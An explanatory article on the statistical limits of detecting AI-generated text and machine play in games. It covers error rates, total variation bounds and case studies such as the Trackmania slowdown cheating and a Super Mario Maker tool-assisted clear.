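# Detecting AI-Generated Game Inputs, Text and Images, and the Limits of Detection as Evidence

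## What a detector is asked to decide

A generative model is a program trained on examples to produce new text, images or actions that resemble them. ChatGPT, for example, writes text, and Midjourney makes pictures. As these programs have spread, competitions, publishers, schools and online communities have banned or restricted their use, and have then had to work out who has broken the rules. Often the person judging has only the finished work as evidence.

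The work being judged may be a run of game inputs, meaning the button presses or mouse movements that a player or a program sends to a game. It may also be a text, such as a story, an essay or an encyclopedia article, or an image or a video. In each case the judge looks for signs, also called tells, which are features of the work that people take to show that a machine made it. A detector is software that scores a finished work as human-made or machine-made.

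### Two kinds of error and the base rate

A detector errs by flagging a human-made work as machine-made, which is a false positive, or by failing to flag a machine-made work, which is a false negative. Suppose that a competition receives 100 works, that machines made 20 of them, and that the organisers run all 100 through a detector with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
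|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Human-made | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all works under review that are machine-made, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of human-made works that the detector flags: 4 of 80, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of machine-made works that it fails to flag: 2 of 20, or 10%. An entrant who denies using AI would want to know the share of flagged works that are human-made, here 4 of 22, or about 18%. This share depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If only 2 of the 100 works were machine-made, the same error rates would give about five false flags and two true ones.

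In a real competition nobody can fill in this table, because nobody knows which works belong in which row. Error rates come from tests on works of known origin, and organisers have to assume that the same rates apply to their entries. Even a low error rate can produce many errors when many works are checked. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that collected more than 75,000 reviews of submitted papers in 2025. At that scale, a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations.

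### The argument behind an accusation

Someone who accuses an author on the strength of the finished work relies on an argument with five steps, whether or not the accuser spells them out:

1. Machine-made work has a feature that human-made work seldom has.
2. This work has that feature.
3. We know how often the feature occurs in human-made work by people like the accused.
4. So a machine probably made this work.
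5. So the accused broke the rule.

Step 3 is easy to leave out. A phrase that is rare among professional novelists may be common among students writing in a second language, in which case its rarity among novelists is no evidence against a student. Step 5 can look like a formality once step 4 is established. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a similar chain, from statistical resemblance to a claim about the type of source, then to a claim about what a particular person did, and finally to a claim that the person broke a rule. Schnell argues that each link needs further evidence or assumptions of its own.

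The sections below test all five steps, starting with step 5, because what a rule forbids determines what the other four steps have to establish.

### Degrees of machine involvement

Step 5 would follow from step 4 if every work were either wholly human-made or wholly machine-made and every rule simply banned machine-made work. A great deal of writing is neither. Saha and colleagues cite usage data for ChatGPT in which nearly two thirds of writing-related exchanges involve changing text that the user supplied. Work of this kind is AI-assisted: a person made it and used a generative model for part of the job. A rough ranking, from least involvement to most, runs as follows:

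- Idea: the model suggests a subject, a plot or an argument, and the person writes every word.
- Translation: the person writes the work in one language and the model puts it into another.
- Polishing: the person writes the work and the model corrects its grammar and smooths its sentences.
- Part generated: the model writes some passages, or expands the person's notes into prose.
- Wholly generated: the person supplies only an instruction.

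The extent of AI involvement also varies in images and games. Software may clean up a photograph, fill in a missing corner or generate the whole image. In a game, it may suggest a strategy, steady the player's aim or play the entire game.

The ranking depends on what one counts. One natural measure is the edit ratio, the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer of the two. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) used this ratio to build a collection of edited texts. Untouched human writing scores 0, and the paper assigned wholly generated text a score of 1. A translation would score close to 1 because nearly every word has changed, even though a person supplied all of its content. A story whose plot came from a model but whose words are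 all the writer's own would score 0.

Readers also cannot tell from a single total how a model changed a text. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates the overall amount of AI editing by multiplying how widely the edits spread by how heavy they are, so lightly editing a whole essay and thoroughly rewriting two paragraphs can produce the same figure. Schnell lists several separate questions, including who supplied the ideas, who determined the structure, who produced the words and who revised them, and he thinks different policies may reasonably put the boundary in different places.

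Even a single kind of AI use can be hard to classify. To create one set of test reviews, Saha and colleagues had a model extract the main points of a human-written review, then had a model write a full review from those points and the paper. The points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679. A reviewer who worked this way might say that the model had only put their judgements into prose. The researchers counted these reviews as violations of a rule that allows only polishing, because the instructions told the model to elaborate, though they also thought "mixed" was the best description.

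### Where rules draw the line

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *AWARDS RULES AND CAMPAIGN PROMOTIONAL REGULATIONS APPROVED FOR 99TH OSCARS* (2026) restrict the writing awards to "human-authored" screenplays and the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". According to PC Gamer's *The Oscars bans generative AI in acting and writing categories*, using generative AI does not in itself affect a film's chances in the other categories, but the Academy will consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work.

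A wholly generated script is plainly ineligible, but the phrase "human-authored" does not by itself settle the case of a writer who took a plot from a model or had a model tighten the dialogue. The Academy has kept the right to ask film-makers for more information about how they used AI and about human authorship, which amounts to deciding such cases one at a time. It has taken the same approach to performances. When reporters asked whether a forthcoming AI-generated performance by the late actor Val Kilmer would be eligible, the Academy declined to say and promised a case-by-case review (Euronews, 2026). The word "demonstrably" also requires proof that a human gave the performance, and a detector's failure to flag the footage would hardly be proof.

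Volunteers on the SCP Wiki, a collaborative fiction site about an invented organisation that contains monsters and strange objects, have tried to define the line more exactly, and have moved it in the process. An early staff proposal banned generative models for anything that readers see, but expressly allowed the grammar checker Grammarly, the translation program DeepL and the use of a model to think up ideas. The drafter reasoned that Grammarly and DeepL used machine learning but did not generate. The drafter also conceded that Photoshop's noise-reduction tools and image generators work in such similar ways that the boundary between them is "very very thin". The Nikon dispute over enhancing versus generating concerned a similar boundary.

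A later staff proposal on the SCP Wiki abandoned the technical distinction. It would ban the use of generative models to "generate, translate, or edit" what readers see, and it moved DeepL to the list of forbidden tools. The drafter argued that translating fiction is creative work, noting that the site already credits translators alongside authors and gives translations their own awards. Authors may not use a model to turn plain dialogue into correct military jargon, so the drafter thought it would be inconsistent to let them use one to translate into French. The drafter expected resistance and made translation a separate question for a vote. The site's membership page, *Join the Site*, is also broad, requiring applicants to promise not to post "any AI-generated or AI-assisted content".

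Other communities allow AI translation. The Silmarillion Writers' Guild, a Tolkien fan fiction archive, bans AI-generated stories but accepts AI translations of stories that people wrote. Wikipedia's rule of March 2026, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to make basic copyedits to their own writing or to translate articles from other languages. For reviewers at scientific conferences, Saha and colleagues distinguish a total ban, as at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, from "polishing-only" policies, as at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. A polishing-only policy lets a model correct and rephrase a review, but the content and core arguments must come from the reviewer.

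| What the model did | Oscar screenplays | SCP, early proposal | SCP, later proposal | Wikipedia articles | Polishing-only reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested the idea | unclear | allowed | not mentioned | not mentioned | forbidden |
| Translated | unclear | allowed with DeepL | forbidden | allowed | not mentioned |
| Polished | unclear | allowed with Grammarly | forbidden | basic copyedits allowed | allowed |
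| Generated part | unclear | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Generated all | ineligible | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The rules agree only on the bottom row and rank the rows above it differently. A conference with a polishing-only policy lets reviewers use a model to word their own arguments but forbids them from using a model's arguments, even reworded, whereas the early SCP proposal did not restrict machine ideas.

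Some rules also depend on facts that can't be found in the work itself. Under the later SCP proposal, staff would remove every AI-generated image, but they would not ban a user who took one from an outside source, cited it properly and, after reasonable checking, did not know it was AI-generated. The proposed ban on machine translation would not apply to translations already on the site, so two stories translated by the same program could be treated differently only because of their dates. In games, a rule can depend on how a player presents the work. A tool-assisted speedrun is a fast playthrough that someone builds input by input with software and openly presents as such. Submitting the same inputs as live play would be cheating.

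### A correct result and an open question

Suppose a student writes an essay alone, asks a model to correct the grammar and smooth the prose, and hands in the result. The college's detector can label text as human-written, AI-polished or AI-generated, and it correctly labels the essay AI-polished. The student broke the rule if the college has copied ICML's total ban, but not if it has copied ICLR's policy. If the course handbook asks only for "the student's own work", the college still has to decide whether that allows AI polishing.

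A rule that allows AI only for polishing can also leave it unclear whether the AI did more than polish. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes add new content when asked only to polish, and that this happened more when the user attached the paper under discussion, left out an explicit instruction to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. Wikipedia's rule warns of the same tendency. So a student who asks only for better grammar may receive an extra argument, which she may or may not notice before submitting. The label "AI-polished" would fairly describe the essay either way, but comparing it with her draft would show whether the model had added anything.

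A correct result is harder to define for a detector with only two labels. Every detector learns from works that somebody has already sorted into classes, and Schnell points out that the sorting follows its own rule, which reduces a complicated history of writing to one word. The detector may match that rule almost perfectly and still be of little use to a college with a different rule. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, has a three-label version because its two-label versions could not separate human writing polished by a model from writing generated by one. Even commercial detectors with an intermediate label classed about 3% of the permitted, polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' hardest test as fully AI-generated.

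People who translate their own words face the same difficulty. In OpenStreetMap's *Reminder of AI and chatbot policy on the forum*, a discussion among contributors to a volunteer mapping project, one user described writing posts in their native language and translating them with a language model to keep the nuances. Other people often assumed a model had written the posts. They were right that a model had produced the English sentences, but the user had written the original posts.

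## How different human and machine work must be for detection to work

Step 1 of an accuser's argument is that machine-made work has some feature that human-made work seldom has. If people and machines produced the same works equally often, no such feature could exist and every detector would be guessing. If they never produced the same work, a good enough detector would make no mistakes. Real cases fall in between, and the size of the difference limits how well any detector can perform. Statistical theory can be used to calculate that limit, but it usually leaves out AI-assisted work.

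### Total variation distance

For a given assignment, a human writer has some probability of producing each possible essay, and so does a machine. The human's probabilities form one probability distribution, and the machine's form another.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A machine essay and a human essay each have some probability of falling in a given group, such as all essays containing a certain word. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities for any group. If the word appeared in 25% of machine essays and 5% of human ones, TV would be at least 0.20, and it would be higher if some other group, however complicated its definition, gave a larger difference.

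A detector also picks out a group of essays, namely those it flags. Its detection rate (the share of machine-made works that it flags) therefore cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine-made essays is 0.1 and the organisers accept wrongly flagging 1% of human essays, no detector can catch more than 11% of the machine-made ones. Better software can bring a detector closer to that limit but not past it.

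Schnell explains TV through the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum, over the whole list of essays, of the smaller of each essay's two probabilities. The overlap equals 1 − TV. If half of the essays under review are machine-made, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is half the overlap. With TV at 0.1, that is 45%, barely better than tossing a coin. Error-free detection needs a TV of 1, which means that no essay a machine might produce could also come from a person. TV can be close to 0 in a game so simple that every good player makes the same inputs.

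### A ceiling on detector performance

Most detectors give each work a score and flag any work that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more machine-made work but also flags more human-made work. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine-made work scores higher than a randomly chosen human-made one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

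Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, a paper that first appeared in 2023, connected the AUROC to TV:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the limit on the detection rate. On the plot, that limit is a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and rises until it reaches 1. The curve cannot go above the line, so the area under the curve leaves out at least the triangle in the top left corner. Two sides of the triangle have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

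| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine-made work caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

When TV is 0.5, the highest possible AUROC is 0.875, but any detector that keeps false positives to 1% must still miss at least 49% of machine-made work. Someone deciding whether to accuse a person cares much more about how much a detector catches at a low false positive rate than about its AUROC.

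Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that as language models improve and their output comes to resemble human writing, the total variation distance (TV) between the two will fall and even the best detector will do only slightly better than guessing. That conclusion depends on how much text the detector has, because the TV between human and machine writing can be much smaller for single sentences than for whole books.

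### How small differences add up

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied to the impossibility claim on this point in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). Their example is a Twitter account that might belong to a person or a bot. One tweet may reveal very little, but an investigator can collect hundreds. If the tweets are independent, the TV between a collection of human tweets and a collection of machine tweets approaches 1 as the collections grow, provided that human and machine tweets differ at all.

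As an invented example, suppose that a turn of phrase occurs in 12% of human sentences and 20% of machine sentences, and that each sentence is independent of the others. The TV for a single sentence is then 0.08. A detector that uses only this feature would count the sentences that contain it and flag a text if the count reached a threshold. The table gives the lowest threshold that keeps false positives to 1% or less, calculated from the binomial distribution.

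| Sentences in the text | TV | Flag if the phrase occurs in at least | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 5 sentences | 0.4% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 13 sentences | 0.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.73 | 21 sentences | 0.7% | 44% |
| 200 | 0.88 | 36 sentences | 0.9% | 78% |

In a text of 10 sentences, a person would use the phrase 1.2 times on average and a machine twice. Chance variation easily hides a gap that small. Lowering the threshold to four sentences with the phrase would flag 2.4% of human texts, which is too many. In 200 sentences, the averages are 24 and 40. The gap is 20 times as wide, but the chance variation in human texts is only about 4.5 times as large, because it rises with the square root of the length.

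The same arithmetic means that small differences take much more text to detect. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples the amount of text required. If machines used the phrase in 16% of sentences instead of 20%, the 200-sentence test would catch only about a quarter of their texts. To catch 78% again, the test would need roughly 700 sentences, the length of a long short story.

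Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, paired with versions that language models wrote from each text's opening words. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source instead of one. They estimated the best possible detector's AUROC from the word sequences in each collection, and the estimate rose from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with six-word sequences. The second result deserves less weight because few six-word sequences occur twice in a collection of 500 passages, so two collections would look different at that level even if the same writers had produced both.

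### Why real sentences are not independent

The table counts 200 sentences as 200 independent pieces of evidence, but sentences in a real text share a subject, a tone and an author. Someone who has just used a phrase may be more likely to use it again, and a passage of dialogue may contain none of the constructions common in the surrounding narration. Each additional sentence therefore adds less evidence than an independent one would.

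Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent sentences. More text still helps, but the amount required increases with the strength of the dependence and the number of sentences that depend on one another. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, account for dependence by discounting the text's length. In one simulation with moderate dependence between neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words), each token counted as about 0.54 of an independent one. With a similar discount, 200 sentences in the invented example would count as a little over 100, and the share of machine texts caught would fall from 78% to about half.

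Their formula for the minimum length of text also has the inverse-square form, so halving the average difference per token quadruples the required length. In the simulation, catching 80% of machine text at 1% false positives took 298 tokens, or around 200 words. Real detectors did worse. With false positives held to 5%, the best of the three that Janga and Zhan tested caught about 11% of 10-token machine passages and 59% of 200-token ones.

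Longer text also helps detection only when an investigator can get it. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that an investigator can prompt a suspected chatbot as often as necessary. A teacher usually has only one essay from each student for each assignment. Collecting more essays from the same student would help only if the student had written them all in the same way, and a student might use a model for one and not the next.

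### Writers who resemble the machine

A more serious form of dependence arises because the 12% in the example is an average over people. Suppose one writer uses the phrase in 20% of her sentences, as the machine does. The detector would flag 3% of her 10-sentence texts and 78% of her 200-sentence texts, because a longer text gives a more precise estimate of her rate, which is the same as the machine's. If one writer in 20 shared this habit, the detector's overall false positive rate could never fall below a twentieth of its detection rate, however long the texts were.

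Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, makes this a general result. Earlier theory compared the machine with a single distribution for human writing, but a university has thousands of students with different habits and usually does not know what any one of them normally writes like. If the university requires a low false positive rate for every student, the limit on detection becomes:

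detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV between the machine and the most machine-like student

If the total variation distance between one student's writing and the machine's is 0.05, and no student may face more than a 1% risk of a false flag, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-made essays, however different everyone else's writing is.

A university might instead accept a higher risk of false positives for some students. In Garland's example, 10% of students have writing within a TV of 0.05 of the machine's, and the detector catches 80% of machine-made essays. Each of those students then faces a false positive rate of at least 75%, so the average over all students is at least 7.5%. If 10,000 students each handed in one honest essay, the detector would flag at least about 750 of them. Nearly all would come from that 10% if the detector made few mistakes on other students' essays.

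Garland chose these illustrative figures to match error rates from earlier tests of detectors, and says that nobody has measured the true values. Garland argues that they are plausible, partly because detectors in 2023 often flagged essays by non-native speakers of English. But Garland's own discussion of measurement implies that those detectors may simply have been poor. The result also applies only to a detector that sees one finished text. A teacher who can compare an essay with a student's earlier writing is asking whether that student wrote it, rather than whether any student might have.

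### How large the difference is today

The theory gives a limit for each value of TV, but not the value itself. Nobody can list every possible essay with its probabilities, so researchers have to infer TV from how well detectors perform. If a detector catches 90% of machine-made texts and flags 1% of human-made ones, TV is at least 0.89 for the texts in that test. A detector's failure proves very little, because a better detector might have succeeded.

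Some tests show a large difference. Schnell describes detectors built for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for postgraduate study, which separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly. TV must have been close to 1 for those essays, so the impossibility argument did not apply. The result may not carry over to another exam, another model or different instructions to the same model, because each would alter the distribution of human essays, machine essays or both.

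Developers can also deliberately make a model's output more like human work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared two ways of getting a model to imitate published authors. When the model received only instructions and examples, the commercial detector Pangram classified 97% of its texts as machine-made. After the model was trained further on the authors' books, a process called fine-tuning, the figure fell to 3%. Fine-tuned output was also harder for people to detect in *When Detection Fails* (2025), where participants sorted human tweets from machine ones with 61.2% accuracy for an ordinary model and 53.9% for a fine-tuned one. They expected machine tweets to have formal language, correct grammar and too many hashtags, which helped with the ordinary model but misled them with the fine-tuned one.

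Neither result proves that TV is small, since a detector trained on the fine-tuned models' output might find differences that Pangram and the participants missed. Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that a model could match human writing exactly, because human writing is so varied. For an accused person, it matters more that a detector's success on ordinary model output does not show how well it would perform on imitations. The people trying hardest to hide their use of AI have the most reason to imitate.

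Even a TV of 1 would not let a detector establish who wrote a text. Schnell distinguishes three tasks, which are judging whether a text looks more like human or machine writing, tracing how it actually came about, and vouching that a named person wrote it in known circumstances. TV measures how well a detector can do the first when there are two possible sources. If a student's sister wrote his essay, a perfect detector would correctly label it human-made even though he didn't write it.

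## Signs of machine play in video games

Someone who suspects machine play in a video game often has better evidence than someone who suspects that an essay was machine-written, because many games can save an input log, a timed record of every input. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from the 1990s, when the shooting game DOOM let players save a performance as a small file containing only their inputs. Other players could load the file and watch the whole run in their own copy of the game.

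An input log also holds far more measurements than an essay does. Many console games run at about 60 frames a second, so a log of one minute of play records whether each button was up or down at about 3,600 moments. These moments are not independent, and neither are the sentences of an essay, but a few minutes of play can still reveal differences too small to detect in a page of prose.

### Tool-assisted speedruns

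Speedrunning is finishing a game as fast as possible under agreed rules. In an ordinary speedrun a person plays live, but the author of a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) works out the inputs slowly, often one frame at a time, and software then enters them with exact timing. Cook and colleagues call this a hybrid because a person discovers the inputs and a machine performs them. They stress that TAS authors work by hand and do not rely on AI search. One author found a single sequence of inputs that completes four Super Mario games at the same moment.

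Speedrunning communities treat tool-assisted speedruns (TAS) as a separate category and often show them at the same events as live runs. A leaderboard for live play compares how well people can carry out a route by hand, without going back to fix mistakes, so someone who enters a TAS there has skipped what the leaderboard measures. The false time also changes what honest players think is possible. According to DEF CON's *Troll Trapping Through TAS Tools* (2024), the summary of a conference talk by Allan Cecil, one cheat in the role-playing game Diablo discouraged its speedrunners for more than a decade. Cecil leads TASBot, a community that plays tool-assisted runs on real consoles.

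### Signs in how someone plays

People have proposed many signs of bots (programs that play a game automatically), but most of these signs work only in some games.

Reaction time is the most obvious sign of machine play. A program that reads the game's internal data can respond on the next frame, while a person usually needs about a fifth of a second, or 12 frames at 60 frames per second, to respond to something unexpected. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) names this as a key difference between bots and people. But a player who has practised a level many times knows where each enemy will appear and can press jump in advance, so the log would show a reaction time of zero or less. Reaction time is useful evidence only when the player could not have predicted the event.

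Frame-perfect timing means pressing a button on the one frame when a trick works. Anyone may do this once by luck, so suspicion falls on players who do it repeatedly without a miss. But people keep getting better at this. Cook and colleagues report that players of Super Mario Bros. used to label many tricks "TAS-only", and that people have since learned to perform some of them, through greater skill or by finding another way to trigger them. On 31 October 2026 the human record for the game fell to 4 minutes 54.299 seconds, which is 0.034 seconds (about two frames) slower than the best tool-assisted run under the same rules. A player that close to the limit has probably pressed nearly the same buttons at nearly the same moments as the software. The total variation distance between live and tool-assisted play therefore shrinks as players improve, and it is smallest for record holders, who attract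 the most suspicion.

Very regular button presses can also be a sign of machine play, because people hold a button for a slightly different time with each press. In a human mouse dataset used in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), clicks lasted 110 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. Clicks sent by ordinary browser-control software lasted less than 2 milliseconds.

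Equipment can blur the difference between human and machine timing. In Downtown Doug Brown's *Are wireless gamepads terrible?* (2024), an engineer programmed a small circuit board to repeatedly press a button for three frames and release it for three, through a wireless controller for Nintendo's Wii U console. The presses should have arrived every 100 milliseconds. Most did, but some gaps measured 66, 83, 116 or 133 milliseconds, so presses were off by as much as two frames. In a log recorded on that console, a perfectly regular machine's timing would have looked slightly human.

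Świechowski and Ślęzak note that people strongly associate pixel-perfect aim with bots. In *PlayerEmbed*, Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) found a group of players in an online platform game whose cursors snapped to positions, which suggested that software was helping them aim. But a threshold based on average players' aim will flag the best players. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite research on the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 in which skill was the most important factor separating one person's playing pattern from another's. Weak players looked like statistical outliers compared with experts. An accuser who has logs only from ordinary players therefore doesn't know how often the feature occurs among people like the accused, which is step 3 of the argument.

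Efficient paths are a sign of machine play in games that reward exploration. Older bots in online role-playing games tended to travel straight from one place to the next while people wandered, as Cavilla and Hudson explain in *Detecting Neural Network Driven Bots in Super Mario Bros* (2025). Efficient paths don't indicate machine play in a speedrun, because every competitor is looking for the shortest path.

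The absence of idle movement has the same weakness. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe players who stop to admire the scenery, or who run in patterns to draw shapes with a magic item that leaves a trail of ice, but human players attempting a record don't do this either.

A strange decision sometimes reveals a machine player better than measurements can. In the game Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, Świechowski and Ślęzak saw a computer player with two soldiers left shoot through one of them to kill the last enemy. The move won the match, but people rarely sacrifice their own soldiers that way. In a bot competition based on Unreal Tournament 2004, judges quickly identified bots that repeated the same mistake or got stuck on the scenery.

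### The Trackmania drivers

Trackmania is a series of racing games in which players compete for the fastest time on each track. They set records by uploading a replay file, which stores their exact inputs. In *Cheating allegations catch up with some of Trackmania's fastest drivers* (May 2021), Clayton wrote that the competition ran largely on trust because players didn't have to supply video of their hands.

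Earlier that year someone had asked a programmer known as Donadigo to display the inputs from a run by Riolu, one of the game's most popular streamers. The steering looked so jittery that Donadigo at first suspected a fault in the display tool, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Top-ranked Trackmania players cheated by slowing down their games*. The tool was working, and Donadigo and another player, Wirtual, began to suspect that Riolu had slowed the game down while driving.

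Slowing the game gives the driver more time to react, but replays always run at normal speed, so the driver's taps appear closer together. Someone who taps the steering key six times a second while the game runs at half speed will appear to tap 12 times a second in the replay. At 40% speed, the same tapping would appear as 15 taps a second.

GGRecon's *Did The Biggest TrackMania Streamer Get Caught Cheating?* describes how the pair established what was normal by looking at how quickly the best players could tap left and right on a keyboard, a controller and a steering wheel. Donadigo wrote a script to search the replays on a fan site for faster steering. They also compared Riolu's offline replays with his driving on livestreams, and found many more bursts of rapid input in the offline ones. This comparison is stronger evidence than input speed alone, because a naturally twitchy driver would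 be twitchy on stream too, although a change of keyboard could in principle explain some of the difference.

The investigators accused seven drivers. The best evidence from outside the logs was a confession by Techno, another leading driver, who told Wirtual that he had played at between 40% and 80% of normal speed to keep up with Riolu. Several other players then came forward. The confessions gave Wirtual and Donadigo runs of known origin to compare with disputed replays. Riolu had not responded to the accusation when Rock Paper Shotgun reported it, so the case against him rested on the logs, the livestreams and the resemblance of his runs to those of drivers who had confessed.

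In July 2021 the game's developer, Nadeo, ran its own check on 400,000 records from the previous 15 years. PC Gamer's *Trackmania dev analyses 15 years' worth of records to root-out the cheaters* quotes the studio's head, Florent Castelnérac, as saying that ten accounts held most of the cheated records and that more than 99% of all the records were fair. By that count, fewer than 4,000 records were cheated. If Nadeo's check had a false positive rate of 1%, it would also have flagged nearly 4,000 honest records. Castelnérac did not explain the method, to avoid helping cheaters, and his announcement gave no error rate. The concentration in ten accounts is somewhat reassuring, because random errors would have been spread across many drivers. However, errors caused by a driver's unusual style or equipment would also have been concentrated in a few accounts.

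The Trackmania logs showed input that nobody could have produced at normal speed. The drivers had chosen and made every input themselves, using software that slowed the race. An accuser who concluded from the logs that a program was driving would have been right that the driver had cheated but wrong about the method.

### Super Mario Maker and other TASBot cases

Super Mario Maker, a Wii U game, let players design levels and share them online. Designers had to finish each level before uploading it, to keep out impossible ones. A group called Team 0% set out to clear every level that only its designer had finished before Nintendo closed the servers on 8 April 2024. In March one level seemed to remain, *Trimming the Herbs* by a designer called Ahoyo. It takes about 15 seconds to finish, and players had failed at it about 280,000 times.

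The suspicious players had no log of Ahoyo's inputs. They knew that he had finished the level once and that some of the best players in the world could not. According to GamesRadar+'s *After 280,000 attempts, the final level of Super Mario Maker turns out*, some members of Team 0% suspected cheating, but prominent members dismissed the idea, partly because nobody seemed to have the tools for a TAS on the Wii U. Ahoyo then confessed that such a tool existed. He had seen a video of an abandoned project, and a friend had reproduced it in two days.

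Ahoyo also gave the TASBot team his file of button presses. The engineer behind the blog Downtown Doug Brown played the file back through a circuit board he had already wired to the buttons of a real controller. The playback beat the level after 50 to 100 attempts. The other attempts failed at random places because the wireless system delayed or lost some presses. Half a year later, he replaced the wireless link with a USB connection, timed the presses by the console's video signal, and cleared the level 39 times in a row.

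The playback confirmed that the file contained a working solution, which someone making a false confession would have struggled to produce. It could not show that Ahoyo had used that file on the day he uploaded the level, and the evidence for that was his own admission.

On 5 April a player called Sanyx beat *Trimming the Herbs* by hand. People had correctly suspected machine play because the level was so difficult, but its difficulty did not mean that no person could finish it. Ahoyo had used the same tool to upload another level, *Bombs5*, which people had already cleared without knowing how he had uploaded it.

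Nintendo's list of players who had finished *Trimming the Herbs* also shows how little a result can reveal about its origin. The engineer's machine-made clear appeared directly below Sanyx's, as the same kind of entry. Hackers had added clears too, including one of 0.014 seconds, which could be rejected without a log or a detector because it is shorter than a single frame of the game.

Two other cases in Cecil's DEF CON talk depended on the rules of the game instead of the player's inputs. One was a long-standing record of 5.51 seconds in Dragster, a 1980 drag-racing game. The talk's references include a mathematical model of the game and a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), played on a real console, that finished in 5.57. Cook and colleagues note that a person can match a perfect TAS but never beat it, because anyone could turn the faster inputs into a new TAS. This argument holds only if the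 TAS is perfect, which the model helps to establish.

The other case was the record in Diablo, which builds its dungeons at random. According to a later PC Gamer headline, investigators reverse-engineered the game and failed to reproduce the run in 2.2 billion possible dungeons. This kind of evidence can show that a record is false without anyone having to decide what human fingers can do, but it is less useful for showing how the claimant made the record.

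### Neural-network players

Most of the signs so far apply to programs that follow fixed instructions. A neural network can learn to play in two main ways, which leave different traces. In reinforcement learning, the network plays the game many times and earns points for good results, so it may develop a style that no person uses. In imitation learning, it is trained on recordings of people playing to predict which input a person would make next. NitroGen, a model from NVIDIA and academic partners, learned by imitation from videos of people playing, and it maps images of the screen to controller inputs.

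A network that predicts human inputs well will tend to react as slowly as people do, hold buttons for uneven lengths of time and make human mistakes, because all of these are in its training data. Several signs of machine play can therefore weaken at once. Świechowski and Ślęzak recommend training on human games when a developer wants believable behaviour, but warn that a model trained on the general population will probably play like an average of its members. Playing this way might itself be a faint sign of machine play, since few real players are average in every respect.

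Developers can get close to human play even without copying recordings. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe an agent for the fighting game Street Fighter IV whose rewards changed during play to suit its opponent's style. It scored 0.64 for human-likeness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the highest-scoring human player and 0.28 to 0.30 for ordinary bots.

Cavilla and Hudson tested whether a detector could recognise a neural-network player from its inputs alone. They built a bot for the first level of Super Mario Bros. and trained it by reinforcement learning, with a point for every step to the right and a penalty for every second on the clock. After nearly 14 days, it reached the end of the level in only about 10% of attempts. They kept the successful runs, which took 66 seconds on average. For human examples, they played the level themselves for about 15 hours, averaging 61 seconds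 per run. This gave them 1,038 bot runs and 1,060 human ones.

They converted each run into a list that recorded, step by step, whether the player was pressing right, A or B. The detector was a temporal convolutional network, a type of neural network that slides small filters along a sequence to find patterns in time. Successive layers look further back, so the network can combine quick button changes with patterns that unfold over many steps. It read the first 1,000 inputs of each run, and Cavilla and Hudson filled out shorter runs with "no button" entries. Cutting the longer runs also kept the detector from simply learning that the bot took more time. They trained it on about 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest:

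| | Flagged as a bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot runs | 208 | 0 | 208 |
| Human runs | 24 | 188 | 212 |

The detector classified 396 of 420 runs correctly, or 94%. It caught every bot run but also flagged 11% of the human ones. Of the runs it flagged, 90% came from the bot, though one sentence in the paper mistakenly gives that figure as the rate at which the detector flags humans. How strongly a flag suggests that a particular runner used a bot would depend on how common bots were among the submissions.

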